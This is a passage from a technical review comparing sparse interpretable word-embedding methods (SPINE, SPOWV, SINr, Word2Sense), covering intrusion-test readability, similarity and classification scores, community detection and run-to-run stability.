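| word2vec: intruders found | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |
| word2vec: all three workers agreed | 18% | 28% | 48% |

With 300 questions per model, SPINE's leads of 33 and 40 points over SPOWV are far too large to be chance.

High agreement among workers doesn't necessarily mean that a dimension is interpretable. On the original GloVe vectors, at least two of the three workers chose the same word in 76% of questions, but the final answer was right in only 23%. So in more than half of the questions, at least two workers chose the same wrong word, compared with the 42% expected from random guessing. Something other than the topic, perhaps rarity or part of speech, must sometimes have made a word stand out.

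The top words of individual dimensions are consistent with the scores. In the word2vec version of SPINE, one of the strongest dimensions for *remote* was about villages, another about hilly and poor regions, and a third about buttons and keyboards, presumably because of remote controls. SPOWV also had a dimension for *remote* with *mountainous* and *highlands*, but another contained *junk, brewer, brewers, taxation, treaty*. SPINE's dimensions overlap, as word factors do. In the GloVe version, two of the three dimensions listed for *mathematics* are about university staff and degrees, and both have *bachelor* among their top words.

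SPINE's values cannot exceed 1, and the partial sparsity loss pushes many of them there, so more than four words may tie for the highest value on a dimension. Which of them appear in the test then depends on how the program breaks ties. If it follows the order of the vocabulary file, it may favour common words, which people find easier to judge. Subramanian and colleagues do not describe their rule, so this effect is hard to assess.

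### Language tasks and word similarity

Subramanian and colleagues repeated most of the 2015 tests, using several kinds of classifier. The last row shows the correlation with human similarity ratings on WS-353, multiplied by 100. The other rows show accuracy in per cent.

| Task | GloVe | SPOWV | SPINE | word2vec | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
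| Question type | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sports news | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Noun phrases | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

SPINE improved on GloVe in all six classification tasks, by an average of 3.1 points. It improved on word2vec in three tasks and did worse in the other three, for an average gain of only 0.5 points, compared with 1.9 for SPOWV. As with the 2015 results, some of the gains may come from the extra dimensions alone.

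Word similarity scores fell with both GloVe and word2vec. The two-point drop with GloVe could be chance, because the vocabulary covered only 294 of the 353 pairs. The drop of almost six points with word2vec is more convincing, although SPOWV lost nearly as much. Subramanian and colleagues used reconstruction loss to select their settings but did not publish its value, so these correlations are their paper's main evidence of how much of the original geometry survived.

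### A comparison on medical words

*Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), by Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is the most useful independent comparison. They trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on more than six billion words of biomedical articles, took the 20,000 most frequent words, and made 1,000-dimensional codes with SPINE and SPOWV. This time the same criterion guided the settings of both methods. For a sample of medical terms, they looked up the top words of every active dimension and preferred settings for which those words lay close together in the original space.

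They did not run an intrusion test, because they had trouble finding enough people with medical knowledge. Instead they adapted a score from *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, which compares dimensions with ready-made categories. Theirs came from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large medical dictionary, and comprised 93 groups with an average of 62 words. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\max_j\frac{|S_j\cap T_i(\gamma n_j)|}{n_j}\times100$$

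where $D$ is the number of dimensions, $S_j$ is a category with $n_j$ words, $T_i(m)$ is the set of the top $m$ words on dimension $i$ (or the bottom $m$, if they match better), and $\gamma$ is a whole number that sets how strict the score is. With $\gamma=1$, a dimension that has 11 words of a 62-word category among its own top 62 scores 17.7.

| | Original | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 8.6 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
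| Skip-gram | 9.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 |

SPINE again scored highest, and SPOWV was again only a little better than the dense vectors. The scoring rule did not favour SPINE, because signed codes such as SPOWV's can match a category at either end of a dimension, while the words at the bottom of a SPINE dimension all have the value zero. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because about half of the vocabulary belongs to no category, a readable dimension may match none of the 93 categories, and even an arbitrary dimension gets some credit for its best match.

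For example, in the GloVe-based SPINE vectors, the top words on the strongest dimension for *insulin* were *rosiglitazone, hyperinsulinemia, igf, hyperglycemia, pioglitazone*, all connected with insulin or diabetes. In the SPOWV vectors, they were *influencing, lobes, macrovascular, abiotic, hydatid*.

This came with worse performance on word similarity. With skip-gram vectors, SPINE's correlation with human ratings fell on all five test sets, and on a set of medical terms it dropped from 0.56 to 0.44. SPOWV stayed within 0.02 of the original on three of the five sets and beat it by 0.03 or more on the other two. Samadi and colleagues call SPINE's loss slight and tolerable, which is fair for GloVe, where the largest drop was 0.06, but generous for skip-gram. Average accuracy on three classification tasks barely changed, from 70.8% before the transformation to 70.4% after, so testing only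 classification would have missed the loss.

### Why sparse coding scored so low

SPOWV's 28% and 42% are far below the 71% reported in its own paper, and the true gap is probably wider. The 71% is the average accuracy of individual judges, while the later figures come from majority votes, which are usually more accurate. For example, three judges who are each right 60% of the time, and whose errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong words, would reach about 72% under the 2018 voting rule.

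Part of the explanation must lie in the test, because the dense vectors' scores fell too. They scored 57% in 2015 but 23% and 26% in 2018, although both teams used GloVe and word2vec vectors trained on the same amounts and kinds of text. The most likely reason is that the 2015 test covered only high-variance dimensions, not a random sample. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* also pools its scores across four embeddings and gives no separate result for GloVe or skip-gram. Half of its questions came from the other two, which had much shorter vectors.

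However, random selection alone does not make SPOWV unreadable. Templeton also drew dimensions at random and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, yet the workers found 77% of the intruders on SPOWV codes. Templeton's questions were probably easier, because they contained only common lower-case words and the intruder could be any such word from the bottom half of the dimension, whether or not it ranked high on another. But on the same kind of question, people found only 31% of the intruders for dense vectors, a few points more than in 2018. An easier test alone is unlikely to have raised SPOWV's score by 35 points or more while barely changing the score for dense vectors.

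The length of the codes more likely explains why Subramanian and colleagues found SPOWV hardly more readable than the original vectors. Templeton used 3,000 dimensions, as the 2015 team had done for their GloVe and skip-gram vectors. Subramanian and colleagues used 1,000 so that both methods would have codes of the same size, which made the SPOWV codes only 3.3 times as long as the input vectors. The 2015 team had chosen between codes ten and 20 times as long as the input, and shorter GloVe codes had scored lower in their language tests. Subramanian and colleagues followed the 2015 team's recommendations for the remaining settings, but those had been chosen for the longer codes. Samadi and colleagues also used 1,000 dimensions and got a similar result. Sparsity may also contribute, since Templeton's SPOWV codes had about 136 active dimensions out of 3,000, half as many as the 2015 codes for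 GloVe.

The tuning target seems to matter less for SPOWV. Subramanian and colleagues optimised SPINE for coherence but used SPOWV settings chosen for word similarity, which clearly favoured SPINE. But when Samadi and colleagues tuned both methods for readability, SPOWV was still well behind, and Templeton got a high score by running the published SPOWV program without any coherence measure.

Nobody appears to have varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the evidence that code length lowered SPOWV's score is circumstantial. The 2018 scores show only that SPINE is much more readable than SPOWV when both have 1,000 dimensions. No one has tested whether SPINE is more readable than SPOWV at 3,000 dimensions, the length at which SPOWV did well.

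### Larger vocabularies and other inputs

SPINE's original experiments covered 17,000 frequent words. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues ran SPINE with the recommended settings on GloVe vectors they had trained on Wikipedia, covering 287,847 words.

| | GloVe | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (average correlation on 13 sets) | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.207 |
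| Analogies answered correctly | 71.0% | 54.5% | 12.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 72.6% | 77.5% | 74.1% |

Here SPINE lost most of the relations between words, and Şenel and colleagues conclude that making the vectors interpretable sacrificed their "semantic functions". SPINE still beat the original vectors at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier needs only a few dimensions that separate praise from complaint, and these can remain even when the rest of the geometry is lost.

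Şenel and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but they had no need to exaggerate SPINE's problems, since SPOWV did well in the same comparison. They attribute part of the problem to vocabulary size. The network had to encode 19 times as many words as in the original experiments, with no more units. Every word also counts equally in SPINE's losses, so the network must devote much of its capacity to rare words, while similarity tests use mostly common ones.

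Poorly matched settings are another possible cause. In the instructions for their program, Subramanian and colleagues warn that different inputs may need very different settings, and that the amount of noise should depend on the range of the input values. Noise that suits one set of GloVe vectors could be too strong for another. The collapse may therefore reflect the recommended settings more than SPINE's limits on these vectors, but it shows that users need to check the result when they apply those settings to a new embedding.

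Prouteau and colleagues, who also tested SPINE's dimensions on French readers, found much smaller losses in English. They trained word2vec on the British National Corpus, with a vocabulary of 58,687 words. SPINE's correlations on three similarity sets were 0.66, 0.57 and 0.54, compared with 0.72, 0.65 and 0.57 for the original vectors. On a smaller American corpus, with about 21,000 words, SPINE lost 0.10, 0.12 and 0.02. The losses were mostly smaller with the larger vocabulary, so vocabulary size alone doesn't explain the collapse, at least up to 59,000 words. These figures slightly overstate SPINE's performance, because Prouteau and colleagues kept its best result from the whole course of training.

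The recommended 4,000 training passes through the British vocabulary took about ten hours on four processor cores, of which word2vec took only eight minutes. The losses kept falling for most of this time, but judging by the similarity scores, 1,000 passes might be enough.

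## SINr (2021): dimensions from groups of co-occurring words

*SINr* (Prouteau, Connes and colleagues, 2021), short for "sparse interpretable node representations", treats the co-occurrence matrix as a network of words, looks for groups of words with many links to one another, and makes each group a dimension. A word's value on a dimension is the share of its links that lead into that group. SINr doesn't need a trained embedding or hours of further training, as SPINE does, or an SVD step, as NNSE does.

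### Graphs with two kinds of nodes

A word graph has a node for each word and links between words that occur near each other. Each link's weight is the number of times its two words do so. The graph contains the same information as the co-occurrence matrix, because a word's row in the matrix lists the weights of its links. That row has as many entries as the vocabulary has words, so the task is to shorten it while keeping the meaning of each entry concrete.

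The idea for this comes from graphs like those of scientific co-authors. Such a graph can link any two people who have written together, or it can link each author to their papers. The second is a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of nodes and links only between the kinds. In their 2024 paper, Prouteau and colleagues cite an earlier proof that every graph has a bipartite form, even when it contains nothing like papers. Cliques, groups in which every node is linked to every other, can take the place of the papers. Their framework looks for the fewest cliques that together contain all the links, and describes each node by the cliques it belongs to.

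Their example has eight nodes, numbered 0 to 7, and 12 links. Nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a clique. Nodes 3 and 4 form a clique of two, and the remaining links form the triangles 4–5–7 and 5–6–7. These four cliques cover every link, so four numbers per node can replace a row of eight, and node 3 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). The shorter vectors preserve all the links, because two nodes are linked exactly when they share a clique.

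But finding the smallest set of cliques is NP-hard, so SINr uses communities instead. A community has many links inside it and few leading out, but some pairs of members may not be linked. In the example, nodes 0 to 3 form one community and nodes 4 to 7 form another. Membership alone no longer shows that 3 and 4 are linked or that 4 and 6 aren't.

### Building and filtering the word graph

For their word experiments, Prouteau and colleagues lowercased the text, joined names such as *emperor julius caesar* into single units, and dropped most words shorter than three letters and all words with fewer than 20 occurrences. They then counted co-occurrences in a sliding window and deleted every link with a negative PMI. The remaining links keep their raw counts as weights. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia table, this filter would delete the link between *cherry* and *computer* but keep the link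 between *information* and *data* at a weight of 3,982, even though those two words co-occur only slightly more often than expected by chance.

The filter has little effect on links between rare words. If two words each occur 20 times in a corpus of 40 million words, and the context window is five words on either side, they would co-occur about 0.0001 times by chance. A single accidental co-occurrence therefore gives them a high PMI, and the link stays. *Statistically validated network for analysing textual data* (Simonetti, Albano and colleagues, 2025) uses communities of words in a similar way to find topics, but tests the statistical significance of each co-occurrence instead.

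### Finding communities

SINr chooses its groups by modularity, which compares the weight of the links inside groups with the weight expected by chance:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{u,v}\left(\Omega_{uv}-\gamma\,\frac{d(u)\,d(v)}{2m}\right)\delta(u,v)$$

Here $\Omega_{uv}$ is the weight of the link between words $u$ and $v$, $d(u)$ is the total weight of all links of $u$, and $m$ is the total weight of all links in the graph. The factor $\delta(u,v)$ is 1 if the two words are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the expected weight between $u$ and $v$ if the links were random but every word kept its total link weight. The ordinary definition sets the resolution $\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the two communities in the eight-node graph have a modularity of 0.41, while a single group of all eight nodes has a modularity of 0.

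The Louvain algorithm starts with every word in its own group. It goes through the words in random order and moves each one to the neighbouring group that raises $Q$ the most. When no move raises $Q$, it treats each group as a single node and starts again, which produces a hierarchy of ever larger groups. It is fast, but it doesn't guarantee the best grouping, and two runs can differ because the order is random.

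With $\gamma=1$, Louvain tends to miss small communities and can produce groups whose members have few links to one another. A higher $\gamma$ makes groups smaller. From the formula, joining two single words raises $Q$ only if

$$\frac{\Omega_{uv}\cdot 2m}{d(u)\,d(v)}>\gamma$$

The logarithm of the left side is the PMI of the two words in the filtered graph. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) found in *Sparser is better* that $\gamma=50$ works best for SINr. At this value, two words can start a group only if they occur together more than 50 times as often as chance predicts, which is a PMI above 5.6. The same rule applies to whole groups in the later rounds.

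Prouteau and colleagues tried three other algorithms. Label propagation, in which each word repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours, sometimes produced many small communities and therefore very long vectors. The other two, Infomap and OSLOM, were slower. Louvain did best on their evaluation tasks.

### Scoring each word

The main version of SINr scores a word by what Prouteau and colleagues call node recall. For word $u$ and community $c$,

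$$\mathrm{NR}_c(u)=\frac{d_c(u)}{d(u)},\qquad d_c(u)=\sum_{v\in c}\Omega_{uv}$$

Suppose a word's links have a total weight of 50, with 30 going to a chemistry group, 15 to a medicine group and 5 to a cooking group. The word's values on those dimensions are 30/50 = 0.6, 15/50 = 0.3 and 5/50 = 0.1, and its other values are zero. Each word belongs to only one group but can have nonzero values on many dimensions, and its values add up to 1.

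Unlike the sparse-coding methods and SPINE, SINr needs no penalty to create zeros and no rule to exclude negative values, because a word without links into a group gets exactly 0 there and counts are never negative. But a word can have as many active dimensions as it has neighbours, so frequent words will tend to have many. The example in SINr's software guide, *Overview*, therefore ends by keeping only the 100 largest values of each word.

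Dividing by $d(u)$ makes no difference to cosine similarity, which ignores the length of vectors. It does change which words come top of a dimension. Without the division, frequent words would lead almost everywhere. With it, a word whose few links all go to one group scores 1, ahead of a common word that is central to the topic but also appears elsewhere. This may be why rare words feature so often in SINr's lists. For *mint*, the top words on the three strongest dimensions were:

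- *tbsp, oregano, diced*
- *Gibson, gigged, charvel*
- *minted, minting, hoards*

The second dimension is about guitars. Prouteau and colleagues attribute it to classified advertisements in their corpus, in which people sell instruments in mint condition.

One result in the 2024 paper does not fit the formula. On five networks of citations, emails, co-authors and friendships, a linear regression predicted each node's number of links almost perfectly from its node-recall vector. But the formula gives shares of a node's links, which don't determine how many links it has. In the eight-node graph, nodes 5 and 6 both have the vector (0, 1), but one has three links and the other has two. The test probably used link weights that had not been divided into shares. This step is worth checking when reimplementing SINr, since the division affects which words represent a dimension.

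### The matrix-factorisation variant

Prouteau and colleagues considered node recall an ad hoc measure and proposed a second version that learns the values. Let $\mathcal A$ be the matrix of link weights and $C$ a matrix with a 1 wherever a word belongs to a community. The word vectors are the rows of the matrix $U$ that minimises the mean squared difference between $\mathcal A$ and $UC^{T}$.

This problem has a simple exact solution because each word belongs to exactly one community. A word's value for a community is the average weight of its links to the members, counting a missing link as 0. If the chemistry, medicine and cooking communities in the earlier example have 10, 30 and 5 members, the word gets 3, 0.5 and 1. Cooking now ranks above medicine because this version divides by the size of the community instead of the word's total link weight.

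Prouteau and colleagues searched for $U$ by gradient descent, with 3,000 passes through the data. On a network of 63,392 Facebook users this took 1.8 hours, compared with under seven seconds for node recall, so they didn't try it on text. The search also seems to have stopped far from the solution. With the exact values, multiplying each average by the group's size and adding up the results would give a node's number of links. But regressions on the learned vectors predicted that number poorly, and on two of the five networks they did worse than always guessing the mean. We therefore can't infer much from the variant's weak results about how the exact version would perform on words.

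### Number of dimensions and running time

Users can't set SINr's number of dimensions directly, because it depends on how many communities the algorithm finds. The table shows results on four corpora. These include results for an earlier version of the method, from Connes and Dugué (2019), *Apprentissage de plongements lexicaux par une approche réseaux complexes*, and results from the French test in Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?* The last column gives the vocabulary size divided by the number of communities.

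| Corpus | Vocabulary | Grouping method | Dimensions | Words per community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, English, since 1980 | 135,000 | Label propagation | about 30,000 | 5 |
| French news | 323,000 | Louvain, first level | 22,807 | 14 |
| French news | 323,000 | Louvain, second level | 4,708 | 69 |
| Open American National Corpus | 20,814 | Louvain, $\gamma=50$ | 4,460 | 5 |
| British National Corpus | 58,687 | Louvain, $\gamma=50$ | 8,454 | 7 |

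These spaces have many more dimensions than SPINE's 1,000, but far fewer than the full co-occurrence table. In the 2019 version, an average word had about 300 active dimensions out of 30,000.

The communities differ greatly in size, which the averages don't show. *Filtering communities in word co-occurrence networks to foster the emergence of meaning* (Béranger, Dugué and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few dimensions are active for many words, while many are active for only a few. Removing dimensions at both extremes left a fifth of them and improved scores on standard tests of word vectors, so many of the smallest communities seem to add little.

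The 2021 paper calls the method "parameter-free", but the 2022 version required choosing a level in the Louvain hierarchy, and later versions require a value for $\gamma$. The choice matters because, on British text, going from 67,260 communities to 4,674 lowered agreement with human similarity ratings on all four test sets. As a rule of thumb, Prouteau and colleagues advise a higher $\gamma$ for larger graphs. Their best values for ordinary networks were between 1 and about 5, whereas the software guide uses 10 for a small collection of books.

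Computing node recall takes one pass over the links, and Louvain's running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. On the British National Corpus, SINr took 535 seconds on four processor cores, including 188 seconds to count co-occurrences. Word2vec finished slightly sooner but used three times as much processor time. SINr can reuse the co-occurrence counts when $\gamma$ changes, so ten runs with different values of $\gamma$ would take about an hour, compared with 80 minutes for ten runs of word2vec. On the French news corpus, SINr took 1 to 1.3 hours, while word2vec and SPINE together took 17.2 hours even with a graphics card.

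### Readable by construction or by later transformation

Besides speed, Prouteau and colleagues cite interpretability as a reason to use SINr. They draw on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, not explanations of opaque ones. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate which inputs led a model to a decision, but the model remains opaque, and LIME requires training a second model. Guillot and colleagues mention medical and legal texts as areas where interpretability matters. The 2022 paper adds that word vectors are often the first component of a language system, so people can understand the whole system only if they can understand the vectors.

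SINr's vectors are unusually easy to check because their values can be traced back to the text. In the example above, the value of 0.3 for medicine comes from links with a total weight of 15, and a reader can look up the words those links connect and the sentences where they occur together. A value in a SPINE code comes from 300 learned weights applied to 300 numbers that have no individual meaning, so a reader can look at the other words on that dimension but can't trace the value to particular sentences.

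Traceable dimensions aren't always readable. The columns of a PPMI table are just as easy to trace, but there are too many of them to be useful. Connes and Dugué found a community of sports (*volleyball, handball, softball*), but also one that mixed *copper* and *iron* with *stand* and *upon*. They warn that readable vectors need precise labels and a reasonable number of active dimensions, not just concrete dimensions. In the French intrusion test, SINr did about as well as SPINE, so building the dimensions from communities gave no clear advantage in readability.

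Rudin's argument also applies to post-processing only when a program keeps using the dense vectors and someone consults the sparse codes to understand them. The codes may then leave out something the program relies on, and the reconstruction error gives some idea of how much. If the program instead takes SPINE codes as its input, the dimensions a person reads are the ones the program uses, rather than an explanation added afterwards. Templeton's film-review classifier used another kind of sparse code in this way.

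But SINr doesn't help in that situation, because it describes the statistics of its own corpus, not the dense model already in use. Even with the same corpus, it would miss whatever the dense model's training added. For example, Zhang and colleagues' word factors showed that fastText treats *sing* like a verb form ending in *-ing*. SINr could not have revealed this, because a graph of co-occurring words contains no information about spelling.

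SINr also lacks the two advantages that Subramanian and colleagues saw in post-processing. It needs the corpus, or at least its co-occurrence counts, and it can't work on vectors from other models, including those that compute a new vector for every sentence.

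## Post-processed and directly built sparse vectors tested side by side

SINr builds its dimensions from word counts, while SPINE derives them from a trained word2vec model. Testing both on the same corpus should show whether either method gives more readable dimensions or preserves more of the relations between words. Few researchers have run such tests, and most of those who did included a method of their own. The SINr project lists three of these studies, from 2022, 2023 and 2024, among its publications.

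### The French intrusion test

In 2022, Prouteau and colleagues trained SPINE and SINr on 330 million words of French news from 1987 to 2007. They kept the 323,000 words that occurred at least ten times. They made one SPINE model from word2vec vectors, with the recommended 1,000 dimensions. They also made two SINr models, with 22,807 and 4,708 dimensions, from a finer and a coarser grouping of the same word graph.

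The researchers drew 200 dimensions from each model. Each question showed a dimension's top three words and an intruder from the bottom 30% of its words, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. In one SINr question, *Intel, microprocesseur, processeur, garder*, the intruder is the verb *garder*, "to keep". They left out most names, because recognising names from two decades of news would test general knowledge.

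The 19 annotators were master's students in language processing. Three or four of them answered each question, without knowing which model it came from. They could choose one word, mark two they hesitated between, or indicate that all four words belonged together or that none did. The table shows the share of each kind of answer.

| Answer | SPINE | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SINr, 4,708 dimensions |
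|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and right | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Saw all four words as related | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Certain, but wrong | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no relation between the words | 19% | 14% | 15% |

Prouteau and colleagues add the first two rows to get 56%, 53% and 60%. But someone who always marked two words at random would include the intruder half the time, so the results from annotators who marked only one word are more informative. These annotators were right 72% of the time for SPINE, 63% for the larger SINr model and 74% for the smaller one, far above the 25% expected by chance. People could evidently see a theme in many dimensions of all three models.

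The differences between the models are too small to rank them, because with 200 dimensions per model, chance alone can move a score by about three points. All three annotators gave the same answer on only 21% of the SPINE questions and on 17% and 13% of the SINr questions, though the many possible answers made full agreement unlikely.

The test included no dimensions from the original word2vec vectors, so it can't show how much either method improved on them. In their 2024 paper, Prouteau and colleagues instead compare SINr's 62%, the sum of the first three rows, with the 26% that word2vec scored in the 2018 English test of SPINE. But the English workers had to pick one word, while the 62% includes hesitations and even answers that identified no intruder.

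The tie between SPINE and SINr is harder to interpret because the test sampled their dimensions differently. Every SPINE dimension was equally likely to be selected, while a SINr dimension was more likely to be selected if more words were active on it. Sampling SINr this way suits a reader who looks up individual words, because they will come across widely shared dimensions most often. But it also meant that SINr's many dimensions with only a few active words had less influence on its score. The paper does not break down the results by the number of active words per dimension, so it is unclear whether this helped or hurt SINr.

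The other problem is that SPINE may have been poorly tuned when SINr tied with it. Prouteau and colleagues used the settings that Subramanian and colleagues recommend. With those settings, SPINE had lost most of the relations between words in Şenel's test on a large English vocabulary, and the French vocabulary was even larger.

### Why SPINE fell from 75% to 36%

In the 2018 test, workers found the intruder on 74.83% of SPINE's dimensions, about twice the French figure. Much of this gap probably comes from the answer format, since the French annotators were not forced to choose one word. If they had been, and those who hesitated between the intruder and another word had been right half the time while those who marked no intruder had guessed, SPINE would have scored 36 + 10 + 5 = 51%. By the same calculation, the SINr models would have scored 47% and 52%.

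Majority voting probably raised the 2018 score too. Judging by how often the three workers agreed, each was right perhaps two-thirds of the time. That leaves a gap of roughly 15 points, even though the French questions had one word fewer.

Prouteau and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to vocabulary. The 2018 test used only 15,000 frequent words. In a vocabulary of 323,000, a dimension's top words can be so rare that readers don't know them, which makes even a coherent dimension look random. If so, the French result partly reflects the rarity of the words the annotators saw, and the dimensions may have been no worse than in 2018.

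### A direct method tested on common words

*Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019) offers a partial check on this explanation, because it used a large vocabulary for training but a small one for testing. It built sparse vectors directly from the co-occurrence counts of 255,434 words in about 3.5 billion words of English. It treated all the words counted near a given word as one document, then ran a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words.

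Merging the most similar of 3,000 initial topics left 2,250. Each word's vector keeps the word's 75 largest topic weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The three strongest dimensions for *tie* are about knots and rope, clothes, and sports results. Sparse coding of dense vectors had also found clothing and sport among the atoms for *tie*, so the two methods can find similar senses.

Panigrahi and colleagues followed the 2018 procedure for the intrusion test but used their own judges. They ranked only 15,000 frequent words on each of 300 random dimensions, and the judges found 75.3% of the intruders. The paper compares this with the 74.8% that the 2018 study reported for SPINE, but the two scores are only roughly comparable because the judges and training texts differed. The scoring was also slightly stricter for *Word2Sense*, because Panigrahi and colleagues counted a question as a failure when all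 three judges disagreed, while the 2018 team picked one of the three answers at random.

This supports the vocabulary explanation. A model of a quarter of a million words can have readable dimensions, at least when people see only the common words on them. It isn't proof, since both the method and the language differ from the French study's. A stronger test would be to restrict the French SPINE and SINr dimensions to frequent words and repeat the same questions.

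Panigrahi and colleagues also compared four sets of vectors on six classification tasks, using word2vec vectors as the input to SPINE and SPOWV. Average accuracy was 86.2% for *Word2Sense*, 85.8% for SPOWV, 85.1% for word2vec and 83.1% for SPINE. The gap between *Word2Sense*, which builds sparse vectors directly, and SPOWV was only 0.4 percentage points, so the result does not show that either approach is clearly better. Panigrahi and colleagues used the recommended settings for SPINE and SPOWV but chose settings for their own method that worked well on their data.

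On word similarity, *Word2Sense* nearly matched word2vec. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.772 on MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs, against 0.780 for word2vec. On a set of rare words, it scored slightly higher, 0.374 to 0.365. These results are good for vectors with at most 75 active dimensions, particularly since Panigrahi and colleagues tried word2vec at five vector lengths and reported the best result.

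### Similarity over ten training runs

In their 2023 study, Guillot and colleagues trained word2vec, SPINE and SINr ten times each on the British National Corpus (BNC) and the much smaller Open American National Corpus (OANC). They gave SPINE as many dimensions as SINr had found communities, 8,454 for the BNC and 4,460 for the OANC. The 2024 paper adds HOPE, which compresses a graph into dense vectors, and a SPINE model with the usual 1,000 dimensions. The table shows average correlations with human ratings on MEN, WS-353 and SCWS, a set of about 2,000 word pairs.

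| | BNC: MEN | WS-353 | SCWS | OANC: MEN | WS-353 | SCWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| SPINE, as long as SINr | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SPINE, 1,000 dimensions | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| SINr | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| HOPE | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

All 12 of the 2024 paper's figures for word2vec and SINr are identical to those from 2023, so the later paper is not an independent replication. The figures are labelled Pearson correlations in the 2023 paper and Spearman correlations in the 2024 paper, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

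SINr matched or slightly outscored SPINE on MEN and WS-353. On SCWS, the order depends on the length of SPINE's vectors. Both usually scored below word2vec, but only SPINE's lower score suggests that conversion lost relations between words, because SINr does not start from dense vectors. HOPE serves as a control because it builds dense vectors from the same word graph as SINr. It never scored higher than SINr and scored much lower on MEN with the larger corpus, so using sparse community vectors did not lower scores relative to this dense method.

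The 2024 paper also tested whether a clustering program could sort words into categories such as birds and vehicles. The score, called purity, is the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The two sparse methods again scored about the same, slightly below the dense vectors. Averaged over five sets of words, purity on the British corpus was 0.70 for word2vec, 0.67 for SINr and 0.66 for SPINE. On the American corpus, it was 0.51 for word2vec and 0.48 for both sparse methods.

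### Similar scores, different neighbours

Conclusions about the dimensions of one model are of limited use if a second run on the same text gives a different space. On the British corpus, the similarity scores barely changed between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.002 for SINr, 0.005 for word2vec and 0.01 for SPINE.

A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable space, however. For their 2024 paper, Prouteau and colleagues took each word's $N$ nearest neighbours in two runs and calculated

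$$\mathrm{varnn}=1-\frac{|\mathrm{nn}_1\cap \mathrm{nn}_2|}{N}$$

where $\mathrm{nn}_1$ and $\mathrm{nn}_2$ are the two sets of neighbours. The value is 0 if the runs agree completely and 1 if they have no neighbours in common. It was between 0.38 and 0.50 for word2vec, lower for SINr, and mostly above 0.8 for SPINE. Two SPINE models with almost the same similarity score thus typically shared fewer than a fifth of a word's neighbours.

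Prouteau and colleagues say that SPINE's instability could be expected because its word2vec input also varies, but the input can't explain all of it. If two word2vec runs differ in half of a word's neighbours, and SPINE replaces a tenth of the neighbours in each, the two SPINE models can differ in at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the neighbours. For the difference to reach 0.8, SPINE must replace at least 15% of its input's neighbours on average, and the true share may be much higher. This assumes that each SPINE run started from one of the word2vec runs in the comparison, as the paper's explanation implies.

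That is more direct evidence of lost geometry than a small drop in a similarity score. Using SPINE with a single set of word2vec vectors avoids variation in the input, but none of these studies measured how much SPINE's output varies when its input stays fixed.

SINr's neighbours are more stable because its only random step is the order in which the Louvain algorithm visits words. Prouteau and colleagues compared the communities from ten runs using normalised mutual information, which measures agreement between two groupings and equals 1 when they are identical. The averages were 0.967 and 0.959. However, even random groupings score high on this measure when they contain thousands of small groups. Two random groupings of the British vocabulary into 8,454 equal-sized communities would score about 0.79, so the neighbour comparison is better evidence of SINr's stability.

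### How many dimensions a reader can take in

The intrusion test covers one dimension at a time. Guillot and colleagues also define vector-level interpretability, which is a speaker's ability to make sense of the set of dimensions active for a word. Their longer SPINE vectors had 8,454 dimensions and were 95% zeros on the British corpus. That leaves about 420 active dimensions per word, far more than anyone could combine into a description.

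Guillot and colleagues propose a target of about ten features, few enough to keep in working memory. They read both feature-norming studies and short-term memory experiments as supporting this number. The best-known source for the memory limit is George Miller's 1956 article on the "magical number seven, plus or minus two".

These reasons concern readers and do not establish whether ten features are enough to distinguish a word from all the others in a large vocabulary. Guillot and colleagues therefore tested how much performance the models retain when most of each word's values are set to zero. They kept only the strongest values, reducing the number per word from 250 to 10. In word2vec, where values can be negative, they kept those with the largest absolute values.

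All three models kept similar scores down to about 50 active dimensions, and SINr improved. Guillot and colleagues suggest that SINr's weakest values are mostly noise, which is plausible because a single accidental co-occurrence is enough to give a word a small value on some community. Scores fell at ten dimensions, most for word2vec, but the remaining values still predicted human ratings to some extent.

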